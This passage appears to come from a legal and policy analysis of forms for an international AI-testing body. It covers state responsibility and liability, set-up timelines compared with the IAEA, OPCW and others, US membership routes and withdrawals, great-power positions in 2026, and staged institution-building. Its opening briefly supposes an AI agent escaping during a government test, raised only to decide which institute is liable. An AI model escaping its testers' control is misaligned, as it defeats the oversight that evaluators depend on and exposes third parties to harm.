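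In an informal network, the rules on state responsibility apply directly. If the British institute runs a test, its conduct counts as Britain's. In a joint test, each government is responsible for its own institute, and an injured state may have to work out which institute's mistake let the agent escape. A private-law body is not a state organ, so its mistakes are not normally attributed to its host state, although the host could be at fault if it knew of a danger and did nothing.

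Space law has a more generous rule for victims. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object must pay for damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. An international organisation can accept the same duty, as ESA has done. The injured party's government claims from the organisation first. If the organisation hasn't paid the agreed or awarded sum within six months, the government can claim the full sum from any member state that is a party to the convention.

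A similar clause for AI tests would address many of the problems that the Tin Council's creditors and the Haitian victims faced, because it provides a solvent defendant and a deadline. However, only governments can use it, so a company would depend on its own government to bring the claim. Member states might also refuse to accept unlimited liability for a model they neither built nor chose to test. A fixed cap, with the developer's insurance covering losses above it, would be easier to negotiate.

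## How fast each form can be set up and which states can join

Rules on liability, data and lawsuits take time to negotiate, and critics often object that a treaty organisation for AI would arrive too late. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into legal existence almost 44 months after President Eisenhower proposed it. At the rate the panel reported, AI agents' capacity would double between six and eleven times in that period.

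### Dates for eight bodies

| Body | First firm proposal | Founding act | Legal capacity | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (treaty) | December 1953 | October 1956, signature | July 1957 | October 1957, first General Conference |
| Chemical weapons organisation, OPCW (treaty) | April 1984, US draft treaty | January 1993, signature | April 1997 | June 1997, first inspections |
| Test-ban commission (resolution) | January 1994, treaty talks begin | November 1996 | November 1996 | March 1997, secretariat opens |
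| Global Fund (Swiss foundation) | April 2001 | January 2002 | January 2002 | April 2002, first grants |
| Financial Stability Board (network, then Swiss association) | November 2008 | April 2009 | January 2013 | June 2009, first meeting |
| The Network (informal) | May 2024 | May 2024 | None of its own | October 2024, first joint test |
| UN scientific panel (hosted) | September 2024, decision in principle | August 2025 | The UN's, from August 2025 | March 2026, first meeting |
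| WAICO (treaty) | July 2025 | July 2026, signature | Not before three ratifications | None by early December 2026 |

The informal bodies started work soonest, but the order changes in the column on legal capacity, which matters more for a body that needs to sign contracts. The Global Fund had its own legal capacity nine months after Kofi Annan proposed the fund, because its founders used Swiss law. The Financial Stability Board existed within five months but did not become a separate legal person until almost four years later. The test-ban commission got its capacity by resolution eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, but the treaty talks had taken nearly three years.

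How quickly a treaty organisation can be set up depends heavily on how many ratifications its treaty requires. The IAEA's statute needed 18 and took effect nine months after it opened for signature. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, followed by a wait of at least 180 days, and took more than four years.

The time recent treaties take to enter into force varies just as widely. Governments adopted the High Seas Treaty in 2023, and it entered into force in January 2026 with 82 ratifications. Its first conference is due by January 2027, according to MercoPress' *High Seas Treaty enters into force* (2026). An agreement on the safety of fishing vessels, adopted in Cape Town in 2012, will take effect only in February 2027. It required 22 states that together had 3,600 large vessels, and 28 had to join before the fleet was big enough (Marine Technology News' *Argentina Accedes Cape Town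 Agreement, Entry into Force February 2027* (2026)). Drafters of an AI treaty might want a similar condition, such as requiring that members together hold most of the world's advanced chips. That would make sure the treaty mattered, but it would also let one or two governments block it indefinitely.

By contrast, WAICO set a threshold of only three, and its founders moved from proposal to signature in a year. The June 2026 paper *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* ranked WAICO last among the AI governance bodies it compared on whether they had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, decision rules and a defined membership. Within weeks, WAICO had a signed text covering all of these, but it was still settling its leadership after the signing, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

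The claim that treaties are too slow for AI is partly right. A treaty can take effect in a year or two if few states have to ratify it and it leaves the international body's difficult powers for later. A treaty with inspectors, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, takes longer, and that convention took longer to negotiate than to ratify.

### What the dates leave out

The eight bodies do very different work, which explains the gap between five months and thirteen years at least as much as their legal forms do. The Network's first operation was to test a model that anyone could download on publicly available questions, while the OPCW's was to send inspectors to chemical weapons sites. The OPCW had a preparatory commission that spent the four years before 1997 hiring and training staff. Without it, the first inspections could hardly have followed within weeks.

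The starting dates are debatable too. The United States proposed an international atomic authority in 1946, and the Soviet Union opposed it. The IAEA took eleven years to set up if we count from that proposal. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, four decades before the treaty talks in the table.

The table leaves out failed attempts. The Cape Town Agreement had two predecessors, from 1977 and 1993, that never entered into force. Governments signed a charter for an International Trade Organization in 1948 and then abandoned it. Talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, so there is still no biological counterpart to the OPCW. Including all attempts would make treaties look slower and riskier. It might do the same for informal networks, but nobody has a good count of the failed ones, because a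 network that stops meeting leaves no unratified text behind.

### How the United States joins a body

The treaty procedure in the US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block a treaty if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the IAEA's statute in June 1957 by 67 votes to 19, and the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 to 26, five days before the convention took effect. In 1999 the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty, with 48 in favour and 51 against.

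A US president can avoid a Senate vote on a treaty by concluding an executive agreement instead, if the commitment falls within the president's own powers or existing law authorises it. President Obama accepted the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. An executive agreement is the fastest way to make a binding commitment, but it doesn't provide funding, which only Congress can appropriate. The next president can also undo it, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice.

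Congress can also authorise membership by an ordinary act or joint resolution, as it did for the World Bank in 1945 and the World Health Organization in 1948. This takes a majority in each house, although the Senate's debate rules usually raise the requirement there to 60 votes. This is probably the most useful of the three routes for an AI evaluator, because the same act could authorise the American contribution, which would also help the evaluator qualify for legal capacity under the 1945 immunities act.

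None of this is necessary for an informal network or a private-law association. A US federal agency can usually join one under its existing powers, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology did with the Network. The US Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and China's central bank all take part in the Financial Stability Board.

The United States can also recognise a body it hasn't joined. For example, Congress has allowed the president to extend the 1945 act to the African Union. A similar one-paragraph law for an evaluator with no American member would settle most of the questions that the Arab Monetary Fund had to litigate in Arizona.

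Whether the EU itself can join a body depends partly on how the membership clause is worded. The EU's AI Office is a member of the Network, and the EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. WAICO's membership clause, as Magliveras describes it, refers only to states. EU countries could apply individually, but they would have to check that WAICO's rules didn't conflict with the AI Act, on which the EU negotiates for all of them. WAICO's Council can also give observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, as SESEC notes, so a government could follow its work without ratifying anything.

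### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected with the UN. The list included bodies of every legal form:

- the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), a treaty organisation;
- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a hosted body;
- the Freedom Online Coalition, an informal group of governments;
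- the World Conservation Union, a Swiss association.

The list also included the International Law Commission and the United Nations University, but not the IAEA, the OPCW or the Network. Two weeks later the United States left the World Health Organization under a separate decision. The 1948 resolution that authorised US membership required the country to give a year's notice and pay that year's dues in full to withdraw. The government gave the notice but left dues unpaid.

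If the United States leaves an international body, a court could hold that the body no longer qualifies for its status in American law, because the 1945 act requires American participation. But the executive order that designated the body remains in place until a president revokes it. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, kept its 1947 designation while the United States was outside it from 1984 to 2003. President Obama designated IRENA in 2015, and the American withdrawal did not by itself cancel that order. A company signing a contract with IRENA in the United States would still want to know whether a judge would give more weight to the order or to the act.

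The other forms are less exposed. The IPCC uses the legal capacity of the World Meteorological Organization, which was not on the list. The World Conservation Union would still be a Swiss association if it lost its American designation, and American courts ordinarily recognise foreign associations and companies. An evaluator that expected the United States to join and leave repeatedly would therefore be safer with legal capacity under some country's ordinary law, even if it also had a treaty. That expectation is realistic, since the United States has rejoined UNESCO twice and is due to leave it for the third time on 31 December 2026.

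### Where the United States, China and the EU stood in late 2026

In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). Seven months earlier, the United States had made a slightly narrower objection, to the UN's scientific panel "as currently constituted" (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

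The US government still takes part in some informal arrangements. It sent a White House adviser to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and it leads Pax Silica, a group built on a non-binding declaration about supply chains for chips and AI. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories, including the EU. The United States thus seems to object more to universal bodies with authority over AI than to cooperation itself.

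China wants both WAICO and a larger role for the UN. At the Security Council in September, it called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative opposed shifting responsibility to international organisations. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed national leaders' September call to explore an international institution for frontier AI. The EU had also welcomed the scientific panel that the United States voted against.

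That doesn't put the EU on the same side as China or Russia. On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia had proposed it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a few companies and states monopolising the technology, but it would not create an institution. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, told RIA Novosti that Western governments were trying to put off important decisions. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

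The Assembly will also hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the plenary is meant to build political support for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Informal meetings normally adopt no resolutions, so supporters of a new body can expect at most to learn who might back one.

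Singapore's proposal is the closest to a treaty. In September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards and pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the Assembly to start negotiations.

Some people who work in or near the UN doubt that a binding treaty can be agreed soon. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the present political climate. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE thought a treaty before the 2027 dialogue would be "difficult". The dialogue itself may not continue past 2027, because the Assembly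 has so far authorised no later session.

At present the Network includes the United States and the EU but not China, and WAICO includes China but not the United States or the EU. All three take part in the Global Dialogue, which has no power to test or inspect anything. A new treaty organisation that includes all three looks unlikely in the next year or two, whatever its ratification threshold.

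### Starting small and converting later

Under a staged approach, governments would begin with a network or a hosted unit and give it legal personality later. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, argued in July that countries could act together before all 193 UN members agreed on a structure (Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Singapore's plan also starts small, with comparable testing methods and reports of cross-border incidents. Founders would learn from this early work which powers an evaluator needs, and could then write a better treaty.

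Conversion worked for the Financial Stability Board and the Square Kilometre Array telescope, whose participants broadly agreed on where they were going.

When states don't agree on a permanent form, the interim one can last for decades. After plans for the International Trade Organization failed, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed much of world trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty organization has been in place since 1996. The states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) still have not agreed on its legal personality.

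Applying a treaty provisionally, before enough states have ratified it, doesn't guarantee that a body will start work quickly either. West African states agreed in 1991 that the protocol for their community court would apply from signature. The protocol entered into force in 1996, and the court began work only in 2001, when its first judges took office (Afronomicslaw).

How much it matters if an interim arrangement lasts depends on its form. The GATT and the test-ban commission did useful work throughout their interim periods, and the commission had the legal capacity it needed from its first day. The OSCE's missions had to hire staff and open bank accounts without legal capacity. The greater danger in a staged approach is therefore that the body acquires employees, money and secrets while it still has a form designed for meetings, rather than that the first stage becomes permanent.

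Founders could guard against this by tying each new task to a legal change. The Network could keep comparing test methods in its current form, but its members could agree that nobody would hire shared staff or accept an unreleased model on the group's behalf until the Network had a host or had become an association. They could also let a two-thirds majority make that change, with dissenting members free to leave, so that one government couldn't hold it up, as happened at the OSCE. A treaty could follow if states ever wanted to give the body powers over themselves, but the body could sign its contracts without one.
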